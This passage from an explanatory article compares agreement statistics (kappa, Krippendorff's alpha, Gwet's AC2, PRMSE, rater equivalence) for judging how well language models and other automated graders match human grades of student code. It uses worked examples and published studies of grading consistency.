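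| Total | 86 | 13 | 1 | 100 |

**Exact agreement** is the share of programs to which the instructor and the model gave the same grade, here 76 + 6 + 1, or 83 per cent. Giving every program an A would score 80 per cent. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021), a study of essay scoring, notes that giving every essay the most common score can be right 60 per cent of the time or more. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) reports exact agreement only as a secondary measure for this reason. Exact agreement also does not show where the errors fall. The instructor gave 20 programs less than an A, and the model gave half of those an A.

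A looser version, adjacent agreement, also accepts grades one step apart. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) uses it on a 10-point scale, where human graders often differ by a point. On a three-letter scale it is close to useless, because the all-A rule scores 95 per cent, almost as high as the model's 99.

**Correlation** measures how closely two sets of grades rise and fall together. It is their covariance (the average product of each pair's distances from the two means) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Here it is 0.59, with the letter grades numbered in equal steps. Correlation does not measure whether the grades are equal. If an instructor gives three programs 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and a model gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the correlation is 1, even though the model's grades are all 0.3 lower. Geijer, Båth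 and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, therefore advise against using correlation in place of a measure of agreement.

The opposite mistake is to compare only the overall distribution of grades. Qiu and colleagues found no linear correlation between their system's scores and human scores, although both sets were skewed in the same direction. They took this shared skew as a sign that the system and the humans recognised similar levels of quality. But two graders can produce equally skewed grades while putting quite different students at the bottom. The averages also differed, at 60 for the system and 81 for the humans.

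**Cohen's kappa** compares exact agreement with the agreement that chance would produce. Chance here means that the instructor and the model keep their own proportions of A, B and C but hand them out with no connection to each other:

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

chance agreement = 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.15 × 0.13 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.708
kappa            = (0.83 - 0.708) / (1 - 0.708)            = 0.42
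```

The all-A rule has a kappa of 0 because its 80 per cent agreement equals the agreement expected by chance. Plain kappa weights all disagreements equally, so giving an A to a C program counts the same as giving it a B.

**Quadratic weighted kappa** corrects this by squaring the distance between the grades. One step apart counts 1 and two steps count 4:

```
weighted kappa = 1 - (observed average squared gap / chance average squared gap)

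observed = (16 × 1 + 1 × 4) / 100  = 0.20
chance   = 0.241 × 1 + 0.051 × 4   = 0.445
weighted kappa = 1 - 0.20 / 0.445  = 0.55
```

The chance line is again based on unconnected grades, which would be one step apart for 24.1 per cent of programs and two steps apart for 5.1 per cent.

*On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (Vaughn and Justice, 2015) shows that the observed part of the formula reduces to the mean squared error. The chance part equals the variance of the instructor's grades, plus the variance of the model's grades, plus the square of the difference between their averages. Weighted kappa is therefore similar to the share of variance explained, except that the chance part also includes the variance of the model's grades.

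Vaughn and Justice prove that, for a linear model, the predictions with the highest weighted kappa are the least-squares predictions stretched away from the mean until they are as spread out as the human grades. If a least-squares model's predictions correlate at 0.6 with the grades it was fitted to, stretching them raises weighted kappa from 0.53 to 0.60. The ranking of students stays the same, but the squared error increases by a quarter. Someone choosing between two models by weighted kappa could therefore pick the one with larger errors.

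Weighted kappa also treats the steps from A to B and from B to C as equal, and its value depends on the number of levels. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Holistic Scores*, merged a six-point essay scale into three levels, partly because they thought the finer distinctions were of little use to students. They also adjusted one model's cut-offs between levels to maximise weighted kappa. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting figure isn't comparable with one for six levels and untuned cut-offs. Geijer and colleagues go further, saying that kappa depends so much on the data that studies can only be compared in broad terms.

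**Krippendorff's alpha** is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The expected disagreement is the average distance between two grades drawn at random from the pooled grades of all graders. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers agree on six of ten yes-or-no items, but alpha is only 0.095.

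Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works for any number of graders and allows for missing grades, which is useful when several assistants grade overlapping parts of the class. The person computing it has to choose how to measure the distance between grades. In another of Krippendorff's examples, with four observers, alpha is 0.74 if the values are treated as labels, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as equally spaced numbers. For the letter-grade table, it is 0.42 with the letters as labels and 0.55 with equal spacing. Geijer and colleagues point out that alpha does not distinguish a consistently harsh grader from an erratic one, since both lower it.

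**Gwet's AC2** starts from a different idea of chance. Gwet, in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, argues that graders don't guess on every case. They recognise the textbook cases and may guess on the hard ones, so only the hard ones can produce agreement by luck. His basic coefficient, AC1, treats grades as labels, and AC2 gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights on a three-letter scale, a one-step gap earns 0.75 and a two-step gap nothing. Real Statistics, a website about statistics in spreadsheets, sets out the calculation, which for this table comes to:

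```
weighted agreement = 0.83 + 0.16 × 0.75                             = 0.95
chance term        = 0.83 × 0.17 + 0.14 × 0.86 + 0.03 × 0.97        = 0.29
AC2                = (0.95 - 0.29) / (1 - 0.29)                     = 0.93
```

The chance term is based on each letter's average share across the two sets of grades (0.83 for A), multiplied by the combined share of the other letters. The general formula also includes a factor that depends on the weights, but it equals 1 with these weights and three grades.

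Giving partial credit for near agreement can by itself change a result a good deal. In one of Gwet's examples, weighting the same ratings this way raises agreement from 62 to 94 per cent and his coefficient from 0.50 to 0.82.

Here are all the measures for the letter-grade table, with the constant predictor beside them:

| Measure | Model | Always A |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 83% | 80% |
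| Adjacent agreement | 99% | 95% |
| Average accuracy (the 2021 formula) | 91% | 87.5% |
| Correlation | 0.59 | Undefined |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.55 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, equal spacing | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| Gwet's AC2, quadratic weights | 0.93 | 0.89 |

A developer could truthfully report this model's agreement with instructors as 99 per cent, 83 per cent or 0.42. A rule that ignores the program does nearly as well as the model on the measures that give the highest figures.

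### When nearly everyone gets an A

Kappa can fall sharply when most programs have the same grade, even if the model's error rates stay the same. If a model correctly grades 90 per cent of A programs and 90 per cent of B programs, then in a class of 500 A's and 500 B's, exact agreement is 90 per cent and kappa is 0.80. In a class of 950 A's and 50 B's, exact agreement is still 90 per cent, but kappa is 0.43. Such skew affects any figure from the C++ course that Rainey and Roberts studied, where most submissions had an A.

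Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, regard this as a paradox that makes kappa misleading. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. The evaluators agreed 84 per cent of the time on whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, but kappa was only 0.04. AC1 was 0.88, much closer to the raw agreement, and Zec and colleagues suggest that it might always be appropriate to use AC1.

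Their own counts point to a problem with that advice. One of the three evaluators answered "individuals" for all 57 trials. That answer may have been correct nearly every time, but someone who never looked at the trials could also have given it, and a coefficient of 0.88 doesn't distinguish the two cases. Grading has the same problem, since the all-A rule scores 0.89 on AC2.

The drop in kappa reflects a real difference in how reliable the model's B's are. In the class with 950 A's, the model gives 140 programs a B, and the instructor gave 95 of those an A. In the balanced class, only one in ten of its B's is wrong, although the model is the same. A student with a B would have good reason to care about that difference. It therefore seems better to treat a low kappa in a skewed class as a reason to look at the table than as an error to fix by switching coefficients.

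Another approach is to report the model's accuracy on each grade separately. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), on language models used as judges, recommends averaging accuracy over the categories and argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true answer is known. In the letter-grade table, the model matches 95 per cent of the instructor's A's, 40 per cent of the B's and 20 per cent of the C's, an average of 52 per cent, against 33 per cent for the all-A rule. This average doesn't fall just because one grade is rare. But it would be 90 per cent in both of the imagined classes, and so would hide the wrong B's. The paper's argument about chance also assumes a known true answer, which design grades don't have.

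No single figure covers all of this, and Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting at least two. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) combines exact agreement, weighted kappa and mean absolute error with the standard deviation of each set of scores, which shows whether a model bunches its scores in the middle. In the letter-grade example, the standard deviation is 0.54 of a letter for the instructor and 0.38 for the model. A developer could easily publish the nine counts as well, which would let readers compute every measure in this section.

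Even a full set of agreement measures does not show what the model responded to in the programs. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, make this objection to relying on weighted kappa or correlation, and propose also testing models on deliberately altered work.

### What the average means for one student

A student receives one grade, not an average. The squared error gives a rough idea of how often that grade would be badly wrong, if one assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero. The square root of the squared error is then the standard deviation of the errors, 0.23 for Craps. The averaged networks' results imply:

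| Assignment | Off by more than 0.1 | Off by more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 16% | Under 0.1% |
| Budget and Rock-Paper-Scissors | 50% | 9% |
| Craps | 66% | 28% |

So about 28 per cent of Craps grades, or 25 students in a class of 90, would be off by more than a quarter of the scale. If each letter covers ten points, an error of more than 0.1 always changes the letter, and most of the class would get the wrong letter.

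The bell curve doesn't fit the Craps errors particularly well. Under a bell curve, the standard deviation of the errors is 1.25 times the average error, whereas for Craps the ratio is 1.41. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, has almost exactly that ratio. It would put about 22 per cent of the grades, or 20 students out of 90, off by more than a quarter of the scale. But it would put nearly 5 per cent off by more than half the scale, compared with 3 per cent under the bell curve. This fits Orr and Russell's suspicion that a handful of very bad predictions hurt the Craps result, but checking it would require the individual errors, which they did not publish.

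The harm an error does depends on how much the design grade counts. If design is a fifth of the assignment, an error of 0.25 moves the assignment grade by five points. Over several assignments the errors may partly cancel. With four equally weighted assignments and unrelated errors of similar size, the typical error in a student's average is half that of a single grade. The errors won't cancel if the model repeatedly makes the same mistake about a student, for instance by penalising a habit of leaving blank lines that the instructor doesn't mind.

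### How much a small test can show

All these figures would differ with another sample of programs. If Orr and Russell held back a fifth of the Craps programs, they tested on 24. The two published errors imply a standard deviation of 0.16 in the size of individual misses, so the 95 per cent confidence interval around the accuracy of 83.67 per cent runs from about 77 to 90. Linear regression's lead of 0.39 points on Craps is tiny compared with the width of that interval. Narrowing the interval to two points either side would take about 250 test programs, more than twice as many as the course collected for Craps in three years.

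Squared error is even less stable in a small test. A single model grade that is off by 0.8 adds 0.027 to the average over 24 programs, which is half of the Craps figure.

Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. For the letter-grade table, with 100 programs, the interval around 0.42 runs from roughly 0.21 to 0.62. With 24 programs in the same proportions, it would run from about 0 to 0.84, so the test could hardly distinguish the model from the all-A rule. Zec and colleagues report a kappa of 0.04 from 57 trials, with an interval from −1 to 1. For the 79 submissions of Qiu and colleagues, the interval around the correlation runs from about −0.38 to 0.05.

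Comparing a model with the constant predictor depends on even fewer programs, because the two often give the same grade. In the letter-grade table, only the model is right on seven programs, and only the all-A rule is right on four. Those 11 programs account for the difference between the model's 83 per cent and the rule's 80 per cent, and 11 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly more than half the time.

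The bootstrap is a common way to find such intervals without a formula. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the test programs, allowing repeats, and recomputes the measure. After many repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results forms the interval. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of language models that diagnose why pupils fail at mathematics, uses 1,000 such samples for each of its agreement figures.

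The analyst has to resample the independent units, which may not be individual grades. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of an automatic grader for programming notebooks, compares 130 pairs of question scores from a homework assignment, but only five students produced them, with 26 questions each. If the system handles one student's writing style badly, that can affect all 26 of that student's pairs. The study therefore treats its homework comparison as descriptive only. Bootstrapping the 130 pairs as if they were independent would make the result look far more certain than data from five students can justify.

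Rare grades are the hardest to test. If 5 per cent of a large course's programs deserve a C, a random test set of 24 has a 29 per cent chance of containing none. The agreement figure would then be the same whether or not the model could recognise a weak program. Instructors can add more low-graded programs to the test, as long as they report the results for each grade separately or weight them to match the real proportions.

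## How consistently instructors grade program design

A model's agreement with instructors is hard to judge without knowing how well two people agree on the same programs. Messer and colleagues measured this with 28 students at King's College London, all in their third year or later. The students worked in seven groups of four, and everyone in a group independently graded the same 40 Java assignments, in two batches of 20 with a two-week gap. The second batch included a hidden copy of one program from the first.

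First-year students wrote the programs, mostly in pairs, for an assignment to simulate predators and prey. The median program had 19 classes and 1,345 lines of code. The graders gave each program four letter grades on a 14-step scale from F to A++. The "code elegance" grade covered the program's overall design, including repeated code and the use of inheritance.

| Skill | Average alpha | Average AC2 | Average change on regrading, in grade steps |
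|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.22 | 0.63 | 1.79 |
| Code elegance | 0.10 | 0.59 | 1.25 |
| Readability | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| Documentation | 0.06 | 0.60 | 1.57 |

An alpha of 0.10 means that four people's grades for the same program differed almost as much as grades for different programs. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions, and no group reached that for any skill.

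Even in the group that agreed best on elegance, with an alpha of 0.30, the four graders never all gave the same elegance grade to any of the 40 programs. One program received a C, a B-, an A- and an A++. The grader who gave the C objected to repetitive code that belonged in a shared parent class, while the one who gave the A- called the program a "solid implementation". Both comments could be accurate, because the rubric leaves graders to decide how much repetition is too much. Across all groups, graders agreed most on the very lowest grades and least on grades between C- and B+.

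### Why alpha and AC2 differ so much

The same grades look far more consistent when measured with AC2. Only about 10 per cent of them were below B-, so two grades picked at random would usually be fairly close. Alpha excludes closeness that random picking would also produce, whereas AC2 counts a good deal of it as agreement.

AC2 can be well above 0 even when grades have nothing to do with the programs. Suppose graders never open the programs and pick grades at random, nine times out of ten among the seven grades from B- to A++ and otherwise among the seven lower grades. Their alpha would be about 0, but their AC2 would be about 0.55, using standard weights for ordered grades. The real graders' AC2 for elegance was barely higher, at 0.59. The comparison is rough because the real grades weren't spread this evenly, but alpha seems the better guide to whether the grades distinguish one program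 from another.

### Regrading the same program

When people graded the hidden copy, their elegance grades changed by an average of 1.25 steps. There are 13 steps between F and A++, so the average change was 9.6 per cent of the scale. By the formula Orr and Russell used for their model in 2021, that is an "average accuracy" of about 90 per cent. Messer and colleagues don't report this figure. It is calculated here from their result and treats all steps as equal.

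The averaged networks scored almost exactly the same on Budget. So a study can produce a result of 90 per cent even when different graders barely agreed. In the invented class, two graders who graded without reading the programs would score 76 per cent against each other, and a rule that gave everyone an A- would score 83 per cent against either of them.

The regrading result is weaker evidence than the comparison between graders, because each person regraded only one program, which Messer and colleagues had chosen to be typical. Six of the 28 graders recognised the repeated program. The average change of 1.25 seems to include them, since 22 whole-number changes can't average exactly 1.25. One of the six suspected plagiarism and changed both sets of grades to F. Of the other 22, only one gave the same four grades both times. In interviews, 24 of the 28 said they had graded consistently.

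Elegance grades changed the least on regrading, but graders agreed with each other far less about elegance than about correctness, as measured by alpha. Messer and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers have settled personal preferences about code. If so, each grader may apply a fairly steady standard that other graders don't share, which would affect what a model learns from their grades.

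### Would trained graders agree more?

The graders had the rubric, the assignment and the template code, but no joint training, and they knew that no student's result depended on them. Messer and colleagues say that 21 of the 28 had never graded before, although their breakdown of experience adds up to 30 people. Graders with up to a year's experience agreed no better than beginners, and very few had more experience than that. The study is therefore a reasonable guide to how consistently new teaching assistants grade, but a poor guide to how consistently experienced instructors do.

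Training probably makes grading more consistent. Messer and colleagues cite a workshop by Borela and Roy that reduced the variance in teaching assistants' grades. Willey and Gardner studied an engineering design course in which tutors graded two benchmark assignments and discussed their grading in small groups. The remaining differences between tutors were small, though students still complained about inconsistency.

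The study closest to program design is by Hicks and Diefes-Dux. In it, supervised undergraduates graded first-year assignments in MATLAB, a language for engineering calculations, mostly on criteria with four levels. They agreed with the course leader 49.4 per cent of the time. Hicks and Diefes-Dux nevertheless concluded that the undergraduates were interpreting the rubric as intended.

Even experienced instructors disagree about what to value when grading. Henderson and colleagues asked 30 instructors to grade two exam answers, chosen to make them weigh good reasoning against correctness. Twelve graded the first answer higher, 13 graded the second higher, and five gave both the same grade.

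Agreement between trained graders in other subjects varies widely. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculated weighted kappa for two public collections of essays, each graded by two trained people. It averaged 0.75 for a set of school essays and 0.50 for essays by learners of English, which were scored on qualities such as cohesion and syntax. As a benchmark for mathematics, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, cite correlations of 0.95 to 0.97 between graders of a Massachusetts state school test. Those graders train on a rubric for each question, discuss borderline answers and must qualify before they start.

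None of these studies asked trained instructors to grade program design, so it isn't clear how far training would raise an alpha of 0.10. Design seems more like essay writing than mathematics, because graders have to weigh several qualities that have no single correct form. A well-trained team could therefore reasonably hope for an agreement of 0.5 to 0.75.

### The highest agreement a perfect model could reach

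Orr and Russell suggest that their model may be close to a realistic ceiling because instructors can't always agree with one another, or even with themselves. They are surely right about instructors, but they did not measure agreement between them, so they could not tell where the ceiling was.

Uto shows how to estimate one. The method comes from classical test theory, which treats each grade as a true score plus an error. The true score is the average grade a program would get from a large pool of qualified graders. Reliability is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences in true score:

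```
grade = true score + error
X     = T + e

reliability = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / (var(T) + var(e))
```

Suppose two graders' errors are unrelated to each other and to the true score. Then the two sets of grades vary together only because they share `T`, and their covariance is `var(T)`. If both graders are equally error-prone, dividing by the product of their standard deviations gives:

```
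correlation of two graders = var(T) / var(X) = reliability
```

Now replace one grader with a perfect model, which returns the true score every time. The covariance with the other grader is still `var(T)`, but the model's grades have a smaller standard deviation because they contain no error:

```
correlation of perfect model and grader
    = var(T) / (sd(T) × sd(X)) = sd(T) / sd(X) = √reliability
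```

If grades have a reliability of 0.5, two graders correlate at 0.5, and a model that predicts the true grade perfectly correlates with either of them at 0.71. Averaging two graders' grades halves the error variance, which raises the highest correlation a model can reach.

| Reliability of one grader | Two graders | Perfect model and one grader | Perfect model and the average of two graders |
|---|---|---|---|
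| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

If the alpha of 0.10 for elegance is roughly a reliability, a model that graded elegance perfectly would correlate at only about 0.32 with one of those graders. A model can still agree with a grader more closely than another grader does, because it need not add a second person's errors to the comparison. Essay-scoring research has nonetheless often treated agreement between humans as the upper limit for a model.

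Uto also calculates a lower target, the agreement that one additional human grader would be expected to reach with the average of two. For the English learners' essays, that target is 0.58, and the limit for a perfect model is 0.82. A standard language model trained on the essays reached a weighted kappa of 0.54, which is higher than the 0.50 between the two human graders but lower than the 0.58 expected of a third.

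These limits apply to weighted kappa as well as correlation if the model's grades have the same average and spread as the human grades. In Uto's simulations on an 11-point scale, the conversion was off by only 0.005 on average. Uto left very skewed grades and very coarse scales for future work, and many courses have both.

### Was the 2021 model near its ceiling?

The same reasoning gives a check on Orr and Russell's suggestion. A perfect model's squared error equals the variance of the grader's errors, because it has no errors of its own. If the averaged networks had reached the ceiling, all of their squared error would have come from the instructors. Assuming bell-shaped errors, two independent gradings of the same program would then differ by these amounts on average:

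| Assignment | Squared error of the averaged networks | Implied average gap between two gradings, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.005 | 8 points |
| Budget and Rock-Paper-Scissors | 0.022 | 17 points |
| Craps | 0.053 | 26 points |

A gap of 8 points is quite believable, so the suggestion may hold for Travel. For it to hold on Craps, two instructors would have to differ by 26 points on a typical program, or between two and three letter grades if each letter covers ten points. Linear regression's lower squared error on Craps also suggests that the networks could have done better, though the test may have been too small to show this reliably.

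The two instructors teaching the course during Orr and Russell's later feedback study could have checked this directly by each grading a sample of the other's programs.

### When a model learns one instructor's habits

Uto's limit assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the grader's. A model trained and tested on one instructor's grades can easily break this assumption, because it can learn the instructor's stable habits, such as taking marks off for blank lines, and these habits are errors relative to the true score.

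Suppose that half the variation in an instructor's grades comes from the true score, a quarter from stable habits unrelated to it, and a quarter from errors that change from day to day. The reliability is 0.5, so the limit should be 0.71. Here is how three possible models would do:

| What the model has learned | Correlation with this instructor | Correlation with the true score |
|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0.71 | 1.00 |
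| The true score plus the instructor's habits | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| The instructor's habits alone | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The second model's agreement with the instructor is well above the supposed limit, so anyone choosing by agreement would prefer it to the perfect model. The third model has learned nothing about design, but it agrees with the instructor exactly as well as a colleague with different habits would.

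Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, make the same point with yes-or-no labels. Suppose human labels are right for 90 items out of 100. A perfect model would agree with the humans on those 90. A worse model could repeat all ten human mistakes and add ten of its own. It would also agree with the humans on 90 items, but it would be right on only 80. To tell the two models apart, one has to know whether each model makes the same mistakes as the humans, as well as how often the humans are wrong.

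Orr and Russell might reply that they intended this, since they wrote that a system should match "the particular standards of an instructor". That aim makes sense for a course with one instructor, where the model's agreement with the instructor is limited by how consistently the instructor would grade the same work twice. It is harder to defend if several people teach the course, because a student's grade would depend on whose old grades had trained the model.

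Training on several graders' work reduces the problem because their individual habits partly cancel out. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, cite evidence that random errors in training grades do little harm. But a habit that all the graders share doesn't cancel out. It also makes their grades agree more closely, so a course that grades programs twice would overestimate how reliable its grading is.

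### Correcting a model's score for grader error

Loukina and colleagues recommend a measure that estimates how well a model predicts the true score, even though nobody can observe it. It is called proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. It resembles the share of variance explained, but it first subtracts the graders' error variance, which a course can estimate by grading some programs twice:

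```
error variance = half the average squared gap between two grades
                 for the same program

PRMSE = 1 - (model's squared error - error variance)
            / (variance of the grades - error variance)
```

If grades from 0 to 1 have a variance of 0.04, and a model's mean squared error against single grades is 0.026, the model explains 1 - 0.026/0.04, or 0.35, of the variance. If two instructors' grades for the same program have an average squared gap of 0.04, the error variance of a single grade is half that, or 0.02. Subtracting 0.02 from both the model's squared error and the grade variance gives a PRMSE of 1 - 0.006/0.02, or 0.70. Most of the model's apparent error was noise in the instructors' grades.

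Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated responses with known true scores. They compared one scoring system's fixed output with scores from simulated graders of different quality. The ordinary share of variance explained ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, depending only on the graders, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80.

The correction relies on assumptions similar to Uto's. Graders' errors must be random and unrelated to the program, so Loukina and colleagues advise having several people grade different sets of work. If one instructor gives both grades, a habit such as penalising blank lines affects both equally, and the formula counts it as part of the true score. PRMSE would then measure how well the model predicts that instructor's usual judgement.

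Orr and Russell report only one design grade per program, so nobody can calculate PRMSE from their published results. Tian and colleagues note that the need for more than one human score limits which collections of student work researchers can use.

### How many graders a model is worth

Resnick and colleagues propose a measure called rater equivalence, which may be easier to explain to a department. A model's rater equivalence is the smallest number of human graders whose combined judgement predicts another grader's grades at least as well as the model does. To find it, an analyst forms panels of one, two, three or more graders, scores each panel on how well it predicts the grades of someone outside it, and plots the scores against panel size as a "power curve". The model's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the model's own score.

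With independent errors and a reliability of 0.5, one grader correlates with another at 0.50. The average of two graders correlates with another grader at 0.58, and the average of three at 0.61. A model that correlates with graders at 0.60 therefore predicts a grader's scores better than the average of two graders does, and slightly worse than the average of three. The model that learned both the true score and one instructor's habits could not be rated this way, because it correlates with that instructor at 0.87, and even an unlimited panel of other instructors would reach only 0.71. The graders used for the comparison should therefore include people whose grades were not used to train the model.

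When there is no objective truth, Resnick and colleagues also advise scoring the model against each grader separately and averaging the results, rather than first merging the graders' judgements into a single answer. This makes sense for program design, where one instructor may reasonably care more about repetition and another about naming. Averaging their grades first would hide that difference.

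Few courses have enough grades per program to measure how consistently instructors grade design. Messer and colleagues have published a suitable collection, Menagerie. It contains 667 submissions from 2017 to 2021, the rubric, and grades and comments for 272 of the programs, nearly all from four graders working independently. It omits the students' original grades because the university's ethics approval did not cover releasing them.

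### Thresholds for acceptable agreement

Many testing organisations use thresholds that Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, restate them. Weighted kappa or correlation between model and human should be at least 0.70, on the reasoning that 0.70 squared is about half the variance in the scores. Agreement should fall less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans, and the average scores should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations. What these rules demand depends heavily on the graders:

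| Threshold | If two graders correlate at 0.5 | If two graders correlate at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of at least 0.70 | Only a nearly perfect model passes | Even a perfect model fails |
| Less than 0.10 below human agreement | A model at 0.41 passes | A model at 0.01 passes |
| Averages within 0.15 standard deviations | Giving everyone the class average passes | Giving everyone the class average passes |

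When graders disagree this much, the first rule rejects good models and the second accepts useless ones. Loukina and colleagues also found the second rule unstable in their simulation, where the same system's agreement with graders exceeded the graders' agreement with each other by 0.05 to 0.30, depending on which graders they used.

Messer and colleagues reject the argument that a model is good enough whenever its grades fall within the range of human grades. They say teachers should fix inconsistent grading instead of using it as a "convenient, low bar" for machines. The argument is also weak because a range that runs from C to A++ for one program would admit almost any grade.

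PRMSE has no established threshold, but Casabianca and colleagues suggest a minimum of 0.70 unless there is other evidence for using the scores. They deliberately worsened the automated scores for one writing question from an English test with 11,532 test takers. In a shortened version of the test, where the question was worth 8.7 per cent of the marks, reducing PRMSE to 0.46 put about 10 per cent of test takers in a different performance level from the one based on human scores. The original automated scores did so for about 1 per cent.

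Casabianca and colleagues add that PRMSE values between 0.70 and roughly 0.95 should be judged by how much the score counts and what depends on it. A design grade worth a fifth of an assignment counts for more within that assignment than their question did within the test, so a course might want a PRMSE well above the minimum. Their experiment covered only one question. They mention another with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and a PRMSE of only 0.25, so a model that passes on one measure may not pass on the other.

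### How many programs to grade twice

Loukina and colleagues recommend grading at least 1,000 pieces of work twice to estimate PRMSE, or perhaps 500 if the graders correlate above 0.65. The number matters, not the percentage of the class. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest PRMSE they obtained for the same simulated system using different pairs of graders:

| Correlation between graders | 100 responses graded twice | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
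|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

With 100 responses and poor graders, the estimates were useless, and some came out above 1, though the true value cannot exceed 1. At ten minutes per program, grading 1,000 programs a second time would take about 167 hours. Few courses could spare that much time, and Orr and Russell collected only 517 programs in three years.

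A smaller sample is still enough to estimate how well the instructors agree. Grading 100 programs twice takes about 17 extra hours. With that sample, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.63. The highest correlation a perfect model could reach with a single instructor's grades is then somewhere between 0.58 and 0.80. That range is too wide to rank two similar models, but it shows that nobody should expect a correlation of 0.9.

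Course staff should choose the programs at random and have a second person grade them without seeing the first grade. Many universities have some work marked a second time, but Messer and colleagues note that the second marker may be able to see the first marker's grades and comments. In that case, agreement partly depends on how willing the second marker is to overrule a colleague.

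## Language models tested against human graders of student code

In published tests of language models as graders of code, correlations with human grades range from slightly below zero to 0.98. Results for essay scoring also vary widely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies and found weighted kappas from 0.00 to 0.97. For code, much of the variation seems to come from differences in what the models were grading and how consistently people had graded it.

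### When most of the grades are A's

Rainey and Roberts trained several versions of two fairly small language models, BART and T5, on their 2,404 C++ submissions. Their "multitask" version of BART predicts a score out of 100 and a letter grade together. It missed the instructor's score by an average of 11.97 points and matched the instructor's letter grade 56.1 per cent of the time.

A rule that gave every program an A would have matched more letter grades than the model did if more than 56.1 per cent of the test programs had received an A. Rainey and Roberts acknowledge that such a rule could look deceptively accurate, but they don't report its score.

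Their macro-F1 of 0.326 is better evidence that the model learned something. The F1 for a letter such as B combines the share of the model's B's that the instructor also graded B with the share of the instructor's B's that the model found. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the five letters, so a rare D counts as much as a common A. The all-A rule scores 0 on four letters, so its macro-F1 can't exceed 0.2. The model clearly beat that but was still far below the maximum of 1.

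Which version is best depends on the measure:

| Version | Average error, points | Same letter | Macro-F1 | Divergence from the true distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, multitask | 11.97 | 56.1% | 0.326 | 0.0071 |
| The same without the rubric | 13.18 | 53.4% | 0.339 | 0.0060 |
| BART, labels blurred near grade boundaries | 11.83 | 48.3% | 0.306 | 0.0023 |
| BART, labels blurred throughout | 11.29 | 45.7% | 0.308 | 0.0183 |
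| T5, fully retrained | 12.01 | 51.4% | 0.331 | 0.0022 |
| True grades shuffled among students | Depends on the grades | Depends on the grades | About 0.20 | 0 |

"Blurred" labels let a program count partly as an A and partly as a B during training. The grades are all for whole assignments, not for design.

### Why matching the distribution says little

The last column of the table shows Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the model gives each grade in the same proportion as the instructor. Rainey and Roberts prioritized this measure over accuracy and trained the model to match the proportions. They concluded that the versions with low divergence grade more like an instructor.

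The shuffled grades in the bottom row show what is wrong with that conclusion. Randomly reassigning the instructor's real grades among the students leaves the proportions unchanged, so the divergence is exactly 0, better than any trained model achieved. But if 60 per cent of the grades are A's, 20 per cent B's, 10 per cent C's and 5 per cent each D's and F's, only about 42 per cent of students get the letter they earned. So although a poor match would show that something is wrong with a model's grades, a good match doesn't show that they went to the right students.

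The same problem affects the conclusion Qiu and colleagues drew from the similar skew of the Mark My Works scores and the tutors' scores. The correlation between the two sets was −0.177.

In the regression that Qiu and colleagues report, the system's score falls by 2.5 points for every ten-point increase in the tutor's grade, whereas it should have risen if the system and the tutors had shared a sense of quality. Inconsistent grading by the tutors could hide some real agreement, but probably not all of it. Even if the tutors had been as inconsistent as the King's College graders were about elegance, a perfect model should have correlated with them at about 0.32, and the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for Mark My Works is about 0.05.

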